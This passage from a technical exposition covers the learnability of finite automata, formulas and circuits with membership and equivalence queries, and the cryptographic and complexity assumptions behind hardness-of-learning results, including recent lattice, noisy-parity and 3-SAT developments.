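Most of those 115,200 queries come from storing every prefix of every counterexample. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a later version that extracts one new state and one new experiment from each counterexample and discards the rest. In the worked run, the first conjectured automaton is in the state represented by the string 1 after reading 1, 11 or 111. The learner replaces the prefix read so far with the string for that state, then makes a membership query on the resulting string.

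| Part read so far | String for its state | Rest of the counterexample | Resulting string | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty | 111 | 111 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 111 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The label changes between the second and third lines, so the conjecture goes wrong at the second 1. It sends 11 to the same state as 1, although appending another 1 to each gives different labels. The learner adds 11 as a new state and "1" as a new experiment. For a long counterexample, the learner can find such a change by binary search, which takes about log₂ m queries. The limit on membership queries falls to n²(1 + k) + n log₂ m, or about 1,330 for the same 20-state automaton.

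A computer has checked a bound of this kind. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, used the proof assistant Agda to verify the query count of L#, a successor of L*. L# learns Mealy machines, which are automata that output a symbol at every step. It needs at most

(k + 1) × n × (n + 1) + (n + 1) × ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 20 states, two input symbols and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, that is 1,408. The learner doesn't need to know n or m in advance.

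### Random examples instead of equivalence queries

If the learner only needs PAC accuracy, it can replace each equivalence query with a test on random labelled examples. A conjecture with error above ε passes a test on q examples with probability at most e^(−εq). But a learner that tests many conjectures has many chances to accept a bad one, so Angluin made the batches grow. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use the following batch size for the i-th conjecture:

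qᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln (1/δ) + i × ln 2).

With a sample of this size, the learner accepts a bad conjecture at the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, so the learner meets the PAC guarantee however many conjectures it makes.

For 5% error and 99% confidence, the first batch needs 106 examples, the second 120 and the twentieth 370. A 20-state automaton takes at most 20 conjectures, so the total is below 4,800. This is more than the counting bound of about 2,770 for automata of that size, but L* also finds the automaton in polynomial time. The counterexamples are no longer than the examples, so the number of membership queries is also polynomial. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) lists polynomial-size automata as hard to PAC-learn from examples alone but tractable when the learner can also ask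 membership queries.

The learner gives up exactness. Suppose the source in the worked run produces strings of ten fair coin tosses. The first conjecture accepts only the string of ten 0s, while the true rule accepts 341 of the 1,024 possible strings, so the conjecture is wrong about a third of the time. The chance that it agrees with the true rule on all 106 examples is less than one in 10¹⁸. But if each symbol is a 1 with probability only 1/100, strings with three or more 1s are so rare that the first conjecture is wrong about once in 9,000 strings. It will usually pass the test, and L* will stop with two states. This still satisfies the PAC definition, but someone who wanted to know how the hidden machine works would get the wrong answer.

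### Why L* needs both kinds of query

An automaton that accepts only a single secret string of n bits needs just n + 2 states. A chain of n + 1 states tracks how many bits of the secret have been read correctly, and the automaton moves to one more, rejecting state after any wrong or extra bit. But a learner using only membership queries may have to test almost every n-bit string to find the secret, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For n = 20, the automaton has 22 states and the learner may need 1,048,575 queries.

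A single equivalence query solves this problem. L* begins by asking about the empty string, 0 and 1. If n is at least 2, the hidden automaton rejects all three, and L* proposes an automaton that rejects everything. The secret is the only string on which this is wrong, so the teacher has to return it as the counterexample. (A learner that could only propose automata accepting one string, and so only guess at the secret, would not get this help.)

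The learner needs the counterexample, because a plain "no" would not be enough. Wissmann verified this in Agda too, with a teacher who always answers "no" and keeps a list of eliminated n-bit strings. Each membership query adds at most one string to the list. Each proposed automaton also adds at most one, which the teacher picks from the n-bit strings it accepts. Any string not on the list could still be the secret without making any earlier answer false. No learner can therefore guarantee success with a number of queries that is polynomial in the number of states.

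Equivalence queries with counterexamples are not enough by themselves either, but for a different reason. Angluin describes a strategy that needs very few queries. The learner proposes the majority vote of all the rules that fit what it knows, so each counterexample eliminates at least half of those rules. The class of 20-state automata would take at most 193 queries, but the learner would have to compute the vote of up to 10⁵⁸ automata. If Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic assumptions hold, their theorem implies that no efficient learner can rely on equivalence queries alone. Random examples can replace equivalence queries, so such a learner could also learn efficiently from passive examples, which the theorem rules out.

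### What malformed strings reveal

In Kearns and Valiant's argument, Eve can supply the learning algorithm with labelled examples, but she can't answer membership queries because the answers come from Alice's automaton, which she doesn't have. The argument therefore doesn't apply to learners that make such queries, and L* does not give Eve a way to break RSA.

A learner that could query the automaton directly would find the key very quickly. In the example with N = 55, Alice multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth of the six numbers on each list, and the label is 1 if the result is odd. In a genuine example, a list that starts with 2 must continue with its square, 4. But a learner with membership queries can ask about a list that contains a single 2 and five 1s.

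| List | Product that Alice's rule computes | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

The label is 0 exactly when the 2 is in one of Alice's positions. The six answers give positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, which stand for the powers 1, 2, 8 and 16. These add up to 27, Alice's secret exponent. The same method would take about 2,000 questions for a 2,048-bit key. It also works on the automaton if the learner repeats each list as many times as the automaton requires.

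These six malformed lists change one position at a time, and none of them can appear among the passive examples. In a genuine list, the first number determines all the others, so the passive examples never show the effect of one position by itself.

L* makes similar queries automatically, without using any facts about RSA or lists of squares. Each entry in its table joins the beginning of one string to a continuation that may have come from another. In Kearns and Valiant's construction, where a string consists of many copies of the same list, this produces strings whose copies don't all match. The hidden automaton still reaches some state and gives an answer on these strings, and different answers reveal different states.

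A formula could block the six questions above by first checking that each number is the square of the one before it, and rejecting the string if not. Angluin's theorem shows that a small automaton has no such general defence. For example, it can't check that all the copies agree, because it would have to remember a whole copy while it reads the next one. For a 40-bit copy, this takes at least 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion.

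Membership queries require a teacher who can answer for any string. A computer program will return some output for a meaningless input, but a person may have no sensible answer. The learner must also be able to restart the machine before each question, which is easy with software but often impossible with other systems.

### Parsers and neural networks as teachers

Programs are convenient teachers because anyone who can run one can make membership queries without seeing its code. Fernando and colleagues apply this to parsers, the parts of programs that check whether an input is well formed. One of their examples is a parser for JSON, a common text format for data. The parser may depart from the official specification in unknown ways, and an automaton learned from its behaviour could show where.

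Most parsers also report where an invalid input went wrong, which tells the learner whether more text could have made the input valid. Fernando and colleagues modified L* to use this information and called the result PL*. They proved that PL* always makes fewer queries than L* if the language contains dead ends, which are strings that no continuation can make valid. To find the secret string, a learner can ask whether any valid string begins with 0, which reveals the first bit. It can find the remaining bits in the same way, so a 20-bit secret takes 20 questions instead of up to about a million.

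L* assumes that every answer is correct. In *CEDAR* (2026), a language model answers the membership queries, sometimes wrongly or inconsistently. The system reconciles repeated answers to the same question, then tests the learned automaton by using it to carry out an instruction. If the automaton reaches an accepting state but the goal has not been achieved, that sequence of events becomes a counterexample. Repeating a question can only correct random errors, so the learner needs evidence from the environment to correct errors that the language model makes every time.

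Da Silva and Yovine used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, as the teacher. It was trained to recognise balanced strings of brackets, such as (()). No finite automaton can do this for brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to count the open ones. They therefore used a version of L* that learns automata which read trees, where each tree represents how the brackets nest. They replaced equivalence queries with random trees, using the batch sizes given above.

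In the first of two runs, the learner assumed that the network rejected every unbalanced string. After 136 membership queries, it had a tree automaton with two states, which gave exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. In the second run, it used the network's real answers about unbalanced strings. This took 13,594 queries and produced an automaton with 53 states. The network had accepted the string in 9,535 of the 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings.

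The success of the first run is weaker evidence than it seems. With only one type of bracket, every balanced string belongs to the language, so the learner would have found the same grammar in any network that accepts all balanced strings. The method also produced two states for an artificial target that accepted every string. The second run shows that the network had not learned to reject unbalanced strings in general, but it doesn't show how often the network fails. The learner chose its queries based on earlier answers, so the 12,001 queries are not a random sample of unbalanced strings.

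## When do queries fail to help?

Finite automata become easy to learn once the learner can choose its own questions, but this isn't true of simple classes in general. If one-way functions exist, small circuits stay hard to learn even with membership queries. Under similar assumptions, so do formulas and several kinds of machine that are only slightly more powerful than a finite automaton. Queries do help with some other classes, most of all when the inputs are uniformly random.

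### Building a pseudorandom function

The proof for small circuits uses a pseudorandom function that Goldreich and colleagues built from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a random n-bit seed into 2n pseudorandom bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

The construction is a tree with the secret key as the seed at the top. The generator turns this seed into a left half and a right half of n bits each, and each half becomes a seed for the next level. The input bits determine a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The string at the end of the path is the function's value, and its first bit can be used as the label if the learner needs yes-or-no labels.

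The table below defines a toy generator with two-bit seeds, which is much too small to be secure.

| Seed | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 11 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 00 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 01 |

Suppose the key is 10 and the input is 010. The left half for 10 is 00, the right half for 00 is 11, and the left half for 11 is 10. The value is therefore 10, and the label is 1.

With 128-bit inputs, the tree has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ endpoints, but nobody has to store it. Anyone with the key can compute any value by running the generator 128 times, so a small circuit can too.

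To show that the function looks random, we replace the tree's contents with coin tosses one level at a time. First, we replace the two strings below the key. An observer who noticed the change could distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which no efficient algorithm can do. The two new strings are random, so they are proper seeds, and we can replace the strings below them in the same way. At the bottom, every endpoint holds its own coin tosses, so the tree is now a random function.

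The tree is too large to replace completely, but an observer who makes q queries sees only q paths. For k-bit inputs, this requires at most kq replacements. If each replacement changes the observer's behaviour with probability at most ε, the total change is at most kqε, the bound Bogdanov and Rosen prove. For example, a million queries to a tree with 128 levels require at most 128 million replacements. If ε is 10⁻²⁰, the observer's total advantage is at most about 10⁻¹².

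### Why no efficient learner succeeds

Suppose that an efficient learner could learn these functions with membership queries. We could then use it to test whether an unknown function comes from such a tree or is truly random:

1. We run the learner and answer all its requests from the unknown function. When it wants a random example, we pick a random input and look up the label. When it makes a membership query, we look up the input it chose.
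2. The learner returns a rule.
3. We pick a new input at random and compare the rule's prediction with the function's label.
4. If they match, we guess that the function comes from a tree.

A learner with 5% error and 99% confidence would match a tree function at least 94% of the time. It would match a random function only about half the time, because the label of an input the learner has not seen is a coin toss. The new input could repeat one the learner has already seen, but with 128-bit inputs and a trillion earlier requests, the chance of this is below one in 10²⁶. The test would therefore distinguish the two kinds of function. This is impossible if the generator is secure, so in that case no such learner exists.

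Servedio traces this observation to Valiant's 1984 paper, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a compact version. The argument also rules out a learner whose rule is right only slightly more than half the time, since repeating the test would reveal even a small difference.

The inputs here are uniformly random, so the result doesn't depend on an unusual source of examples. For passive examples, *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) extends it to a source that draws uniformly from any set of inputs, provided that the set is larger than polynomial. (If the set were smaller, a learner could see nearly all of it and memorise the labels.)

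A learner with membership queries could recover the secret key in Kearns and Valiant's automata by combining the answers to a few malformed strings. A pseudorandom function has no malformed inputs, and to an efficient learner, each answer looks like an independent coin toss.

### Formulas and slightly stronger automata

The tree runs the generator once for each input bit, each time on the result of the previous run. This takes a deep circuit, so the construction doesn't show that formulas or weaker classes are hard to learn. Angluin and Kharitonov used encryption instead in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991, full version 1995).

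In Kearns and Valiant's argument, Eve can make her own examples of decryption but can't answer membership queries. Angluin and Kharitonov give her a machine that decrypts anything she submits, but take it away before she receives the message she wants to read. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. If an efficient learner could learn the decryption rule with queries, Eve could run the learner, use the machine to answer its queries, and then decrypt the intercepted message with the learned rule. So if a cipher resists this attack, no efficient learner can learn its decryption rule, even with queries.

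Naor and Yung had recently built the first cipher of this kind. Angluin and Kharitonov combined later versions of it with Kearns and Valiant's method of moving work into the input. They needed only the assumptions that Kearns and Valiant had used: that it is hard to invert RSA, to factor Blum integers, or to tell which numbers are squares modulo N. Under any of these, the following classes remain hard to learn with membership queries:

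- Boolean formulas, even if each variable appears at most three times
- intersections of finite automata, which accept a string if every automaton in a collection accepts it
- nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs), which may have several possible next states for the same symbol and accept a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

These results don't contradict Angluin's theorem about L*. L* learns Kearns and Valiant's automata by asking about strings whose copies of the input don't match, and a small automaton can't recognise all such strings.

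An intersection of automata can easily recognise strings whose copies don't match. For a 40-bit input, one automaton does the calculation, and 40 others each check that one bit has the same value in every copy. Each checking automaton tracks its position within the copy and the bit's expected value, which takes about 120 states. With 20 copies, as in the earlier example, the automata have fewer than 7,000 states in total. The intersection rejects every mismatched string, so the learner gains nothing by asking about one. An NFA can instead accept every mismatched string. It begins by choosing either to do the calculation or to check one bit position for a mismatch, and it accepts if it finds one.

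The limit of three appearances per variable comes from a similar check. Efficient algorithms can learn formulas with queries if each variable appears only once. Angluin and Kharitonov take an arbitrary formula, replace each appearance of a variable with a separate copy, and add a test that all copies of the same variable agree. For three copies, the test is that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first. Each copy therefore appears three times, twice in the test and once in the rewritten formula.

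They also show that L* depends on queries about strings the source never produces. If the learner can query only strings the source might produce, finite automata become hard to learn again, under the same kind of assumptions.

### DNF formulas and digital signatures

A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is an OR of any number of ANDs. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that DNF formulas are either efficiently learnable from passive examples alone or not efficiently learnable even with membership queries. Either way, the queries don't change whether efficient learning is possible. Angluin and Kharitonov could not show that DNF formulas are hard to learn. Their proof assumes that some one-way function is hard to invert even for polynomial-size circuits, and the passive learner only has to handle sources that a polynomial-size circuit could generate.

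The proof uses digital signatures. A signer with a secret key can attach a signature to any message, and anyone can check it with a public key. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages of their choice.

The argument is easier to describe for an AND of ORs, which becomes a DNF formula if we reverse every label. Suppose we have an algorithm that learns such formulas with queries, and we want to use it to learn a hidden formula from passive examples only. We have the algorithm learn a larger formula, whose input has three parts: an original input, a signature, and a step-by-step record of checking the signature. The larger formula accepts if the hidden formula accepts the original input, the signature is valid and the record is correct. We include the record because an AND of ORs may be too weak to check a signature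 directly, but it can check that each step in the record follows from the previous one.

We generate the signing keys ourselves and keep the secret key from the algorithm. Whenever a passive example arrives, we sign it, add the record and pass it on with its original label. When the algorithm makes a membership query, there are three possibilities:

- If the signature or the record is wrong, the larger formula must reject the string, so we answer 0.
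- If the signature is valid and belongs to an example that we have already signed, we repeat that example's label.
- If the signature is valid and belongs to a new input, we don't know the answer. But the algorithm has then forged a signature, and no efficient algorithm can do this except with negligible probability.

We can therefore answer practically every query without asking a teacher, so an algorithm that learns with queries gives us one that learns without them.

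The theorem doesn't show which of its two alternatives is true, but later work suggests that the second is. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's assumption about random K-SAT puzzles implies that DNF formulas are hard to learn from passive examples if the number of ANDs grows faster than log n. Daniely and Vardi's assumption about local generators implies the same for any number of ANDs that grows with n. If either assumption is true and the signature scheme is secure, DNF formulas are hard to learn with queries too.

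This argument works only for unusual sources, where the learner sees signed inputs and can't produce more of them itself. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help in learning DNF formulas when the learner can generate examples from the source on its own.

### Regular expressions

Search tools and programming languages use patterns called regular expressions. A regular expression combines symbols by placing them in sequence, listing them as alternatives (written |), or repeating them any number of times (written \*). Regular expressions describe exactly the same languages as finite automata, but this does not mean that L* makes them learnable as well.

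L* takes time polynomial in the number of states of the automaton, which can be exponential in the length of a regular expression for the same language. For example, the expression (0|1)\*1 followed by 19 copies of (0|1) describes all strings in which the 20th symbol from the end is 1. The expression has about 60 symbols, not counting parentheses, but a deterministic finite automaton for the language has to track the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or more than a million.

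Attias and colleagues showed that this difficulty is not specific to L*. They translate DNF formulas into regular expressions that are not much longer. For example, (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR x₃ becomes

10(0|1) | (0|1)(0|1)1.

Each AND becomes a pattern that fixes the bits in that AND and allows either value for the others. An efficient learner for short regular expressions would therefore also learn DNF formulas. Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem and the later results on DNF together imply that no such learner exists, even with queries, if the assumptions behind those results are true.

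Some versions of the notation also allow intersection, which requires a string to match two patterns, or complement, which requires it not to match a pattern. With either operation, a short regular expression can represent any small formula. Kharitonov proved in 1993 that small formulas are hard to learn with queries even on uniformly random inputs, so the same is true of these extended expressions.

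The table compares these classes. "Hard" means that no efficient algorithm exists under assumptions like those discussed above. Attias and colleagues reported the two open entries as open in October 2025.

| Class, limited to polynomial size | Passive examples, any source | Passive examples, uniform inputs | With queries, any source | With queries, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Hard | Hard | Efficient | Efficient |
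| NFAs | Hard | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expressions | Hard | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Regular expressions with intersection or complement | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Circuits | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The first three rows describe the same set of languages. Attias and colleagues conclude that learning depends on how long a rule's description is in a particular notation, not on which languages the notation can express.

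### Where queries help

Queries help most clearly when a rule depends on only k of its n input bits and the learner doesn't know which ones. Suppose k is 10 and n is 1,000. The learner starts with two inputs that have different labels. It takes the first input, changes half of the differing bits to match the second, and asks for the label of the result. It then keeps the new input and whichever original has a different label from it. These two differ in only half as many bits as the original pair. After about 10 such queries, the learner has two inputs that differ in a single bit but still have different labels, so that bit must be relevant.

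To find the others, the learner holds the known relevant bits fixed and varies the rest at random until the label changes. If any of the remaining bits matter, the rarer label appears on at least one in 1,024 random inputs, so a few thousand tries are usually enough. The method takes time polynomial in n and 2^k. The fastest algorithm that Servedio reports for learning from passive examples with uniform inputs takes time about n^(0.6k), which is 10¹⁸ for these numbers.

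Queries also make decision trees easier to learn. A decision tree looks at one input bit at a time, and each answer leads either to another bit or to a final label. In 1993, Kushilevitz and Mansour gave an efficient algorithm for learning them with queries on uniform inputs. It uses the fact that any rule on n bits, with labels written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of parity functions whose squared weights add up to 1. For a small decision tree, a small number of parities account for nearly all of that total, and the learner has to find them among 2ⁿ candidates.

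It does so by deciding one bit position at a time whether the parity includes it. At each stage, the learner estimates the total squared weight of all parities that fit its choices so far, and drops any set of choices whose total is too small. Since the squared weights add up to 1, at most 100 sets of choices can have a total of 1/100 or more. The estimates require pairs of inputs that agree on every position the learner has not yet decided. With 1,000 bits, two random examples will practically never agree on so many positions, but a learner with membership queries can ask for such a pair.

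Jackson extended this method to DNF formulas in 1997. For every DNF formula, some parity predicts it slightly better than guessing. Jackson's algorithm finds such a parity, gives more weight to the inputs the parity gets wrong, and searches again. It then combines the parities into an accurate rule. This result is consistent with Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem because their proof needs signed inputs, and a uniformly random string almost never contains a valid signature.

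DNF formulas are easier to learn on uniform inputs, even without queries. An AND of 30 variables is true for only about one in a billion random inputs, so the learner can ignore long ANDs. The resulting algorithm takes time n^O(log(n/ε)), where ε is the allowed error. This running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

| Class | Passive examples, uniform inputs | With queries, uniform inputs |
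|---|---|---|
| Rules that depend on k of n bits | About n^(0.6k) | Polynomial in n and 2^k |
| Decision trees with s final labels | n^O(log s) | Polynomial in n, s and 1/ε |
| DNF formulas with s ANDs (s polynomial in n) | n^O(log(n/ε)) | Polynomial in n, s and 1/ε |

Queries can help even when inputs are not uniform. They let efficient algorithms learn polynomial-size decision trees for any source, and the search for relevant bits can also be adapted to any source.

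### Constant-depth circuits

A DNF formula has two layers of gates, a layer of ANDs feeding into one OR. A constant-depth circuit may have any fixed number of layers, d, and each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed in 1989 how to learn these circuits from passive examples on uniform inputs in time n^O((log(n/ε))^d). Their method estimates the weight of every parity of a few bits, because these parities carry almost all of such a circuit's weight.

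This time is quasi-polynomial for every fixed d. Kharitonov proved in 1993 that it is close to the best possible, even with membership queries, if factoring random Blum integers takes more than a certain subexponential time. Under this assumption, Jackson's result therefore does not extend to every fixed number of layers.

Learning is harder still for circuits built from majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Naor and Reingold proved that such circuits can compute pseudorandom functions with just five layers, if factoring Blum integers takes more than polynomial time. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, even with membership queries and uniform inputs.

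## How firm are the assumptions, and do the hard cases resemble ordinary data?

The hardness results for automata, formulas and circuits rest on several different assumptions, so if one proved false, that would not make all of these classes easy to learn. In 2026, AI systems refuted a well-known hypothesis about logic puzzles and found new attacks on some ciphers, but these results do not make any of the classes efficiently learnable.

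| Hard to learn | Assumption | Does a known quantum algorithm break it in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| Small circuits, even with queries and uniform inputs | Some one-way function exists | No |
| Formulas and finite automata from passive examples; formulas, NFAs and intersections of automata with queries | It is hard to invert RSA, factor Blum integers or recognise squares modulo N | Yes |
| Five-layer majority circuits, even with queries and uniform inputs | It is hard to factor Blum integers | Yes |
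| Finite automata and intersections of half-spaces from passive examples | Learning with errors, a lattice problem, is hard | No |
| Finite automata and DNF formulas from passive examples | It is hard to recognise random K-SAT puzzles as unsolvable | No |
| Finite automata from uniformly random strings; DNF formulas from passive examples | Suitable local pseudorandom generators exist | No |
| Finite automata from uniformly random strings with some wrong labels | Noisy parity is hard | No |
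| Small decision trees and DNF formulas from uniform inputs with some wrong labels | Sparse noisy parity is hard | No |

Finite automata appear in five rows, and only one of those rows depends on factoring or RSA. The assumptions are not completely independent, because they all fail if P equals NP.

### Factoring and lattices

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. Anyone who can factor N can also invert RSA and recognise squares modulo N. Shor's algorithm does not make automata easy to learn on an ordinary computer, though. Kearns and Valiant's argument turns a learner that runs on an ordinary computer into a factoring method that also runs on one, whereas Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer. Their argument does not rule out an efficient quantum learner.

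The assumption is also about how an attack's running time grows with key length. An attack on keys of one size, such as 1,024-bit RSA, would matter for learning theory only if its running time grew at most polynomially as keys got longer.

If problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as they seem, they can rule out quantum learners too. In learning with errors, the learner tries to recover a secret list of n numbers modulo q. Each example gives n random multipliers and the resulting weighted sum modulo q, with a small random error added. If the secret numbers are 3 and 5, the modulus is 17 and the multipliers are 4 and 7, the sum is 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 changes it to 14. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005, built a public-key cipher from it, and proved that an efficient algorithm for learning with errors would give an efficient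 quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems.

To decrypt a message in this cipher, the owner of the key computes a weighted sum modulo q and compares it with one more number. An automaton can do this with about n × q × log₂ q states, because it only has to remember its place and the running total. An efficient learner for automata would therefore break Regev's cipher as well as RSA. Klivans and Sherstov used the cipher in 2006 to show that intersections of half-spaces are hard to learn. (A half-space accepts an input if a weighted sum of its bits reaches some threshold.)

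In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes ciphers faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as n^O(log n) for a fixed number of components of size n. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when n is extremely large, whereas the standard ciphers use 256, 512 or 1,024. The learning results don't need structured lattices, and CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured ones. It adds that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

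*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for unstructured learning with errors that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), slightly less than exponential. It applies if the modulus q is polynomial in n and the errors are smaller than any positive power of n, or if the errors are polynomial and q is larger than any polynomial. Neither case covers Regev's guarantee for polynomial q, which requires errors of at least about √n.

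*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. No learning result in the table depends on the security of HAWK or AES. Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem about DNF formulas does use digital signatures, but any secure scheme will do, and any one-way function is enough to build one.

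### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that deciding whether a 3-SAT formula (a K-SAT puzzle with K = 3) has a solution takes at least 2^(εn) time for n variables and some constant ε > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

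2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^c for any fixed c < 1. Brunner and colleagues therefore recommend the older, weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0.

The new algorithms also work for K-SAT with any fixed K, so they apply to the random puzzles that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz use. But that proof assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm can recognise most of these puzzles as unsolvable, and the new algorithms take far longer than polynomial time, so they don't contradict it. They also apply to Daniely and Vardi's local generators, where each output bit restricts only k bits of the seed, so finding the seed is a puzzle of this type. Here too, the new algorithms would take subexponential but not polynomial time.

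The algorithms also don't help at any practical size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same grid-based design would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to turn the method into an attack on some structured lattice problems, but the attack doesn't help at practical sizes either.

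### Noisy parity

In the noisy parity problem, the learner sees labeled, uniformly random n-bit inputs and must find a hidden set of bit positions. The correct label is the parity of the bits in those positions, but each label is independently wrong with probability η. This is learning with errors with a modulus of 2.

Gaussian elimination fails here because it adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time. A sum of 20 equations is wrong 49.4% of the time, so it contains almost no information.

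A learner could instead pick n equations and solve them, which gives the true set if all n labels are right. It can check the answer on new examples, since the true set predicts 90% of the labels and any other set about half. For 193-bit inputs, this works about once in 680 million tries, which a computer can feasibly do. But doubling the number of bits squares the number of tries, so 386 bits take about 5 × 10¹⁷ tries and 772 bits take about 2 × 10³⁵.

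Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, list the best running times known in June 2026:

| Number of examples | Running time |
|---|---|
| Any number that determines the hidden set | 2^O(ηn) |
| At least n^(1+c), for some constant c > 0 | 2^O(n/log log n) |
| At least 2^Ω(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |

The Blum, Kalai and Wasserman method in the last row needs so many examples because it looks for pairs of inputs that agree on a whole block of positions. Adding such a pair cancels the block at once, so each final equation sums far fewer examples than in Gaussian elimination.

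In noisy parity, unlike in Kearns and Valiant's construction, the hard cases are typical ones, with random inputs and a randomly chosen rule. A learner can turn any noisy parity problem into one with a uniformly random hidden set by picking a random set of positions and flipping the label of every input that has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Solving the new problem reveals the original set, so an algorithm that works for 1% of hidden sets can find any of them after enough attempts.

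This argument doesn't show that the problem is hard to begin with. Learning with errors has Regev's guarantee, but earlier guarantees for noisy parity only covered noise rates very close to 1/2. Aggarwal and colleagues extended them to much lower rates, such as 1/√n, which allow public-key encryption. They had to assume that two problems about error-correcting codes are hard at the same time, and they know of no earlier study of this assumption. According to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says Next-Generation Model Solved 10 Major Open Problems*, OpenAI announced a stronger hardness result for a lattice problem in August 2026, with implications for decoding binary codes. The result starts from 3-SAT and concerns the hardest codes, whereas noisy parity uses random ones.

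An automaton with 2n + 1 states can compute any parity of n bits, because it only needs to track its position and whether the number of 1s so far among the parity's bits is odd. So if noisy parity is hard to learn, automata are also hard to learn from uniformly random strings when some labels are wrong.

In sparse noisy parity, the hidden set contains only k positions, and trying every set takes about n^k time. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) reports an algorithm that takes about n^(0.8k) time for any rule that depends on k bits. With 1,000 bits and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ steps, compared with 10¹⁸ when all the labels are correct. A parity of log₂ n bits fits in a decision tree with n leaves, so if such parities are hard to learn from noisy labels, small decision trees are too.

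Feldman and colleagues proved in 2006 that an efficient algorithm for sparse noisy parity with about log n hidden positions would also settle an older question, by giving an efficient way to learn DNF formulas from uniform inputs without queries. No such algorithm is known. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* still listed polynomial-time learning of noisy parity as an open question in September 2026.

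Quantum computers help if the data is also quantum. A quantum example is a single physical state that combines every input with its label. With such examples, *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* gives a running time of 2^(6k) times a polynomial in n for learning rules that depend on k of the n input bits. Ordinary records of inputs and labels are not in this form, and no polynomial-time quantum algorithm is known for noisy parity with ordinary examples.

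### Why NP-hardness has not been enough

P ≠ NP would be a safer foundation than any of these assumptions, because each of them implies it. Colouring arguments can't provide this foundation when the learner may choose its own format, and Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that the obstacle is more general. They considered proofs that a class of small circuits is hard to learn improperly unless NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. If such a proof converted an NP problem into a set of learning problems, all prepared before the learner solves any of them, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a fixed level. This hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes that begins with P and NP, and most researchers think its collapse is unlikely. A proof could still succeed if it used the learner's earlier answers to choose later problems.

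Blanc, Koch and colleagues avoided the barrier in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) by limiting the number of examples. Each rule in their class has its own logic puzzle with n variables. An input consists of a puzzle and a position. If the puzzle is the rule's own, the label is the bit at that position in a solution encoded with an error-correcting code. Otherwise, the label is 0.

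One example with the right puzzle identifies the rule. A learner with unlimited time could solve the puzzle and predict every label. A fast learner can also succeed if the number of examples is proportional to n, because the labels then reveal most of the encoded solution.

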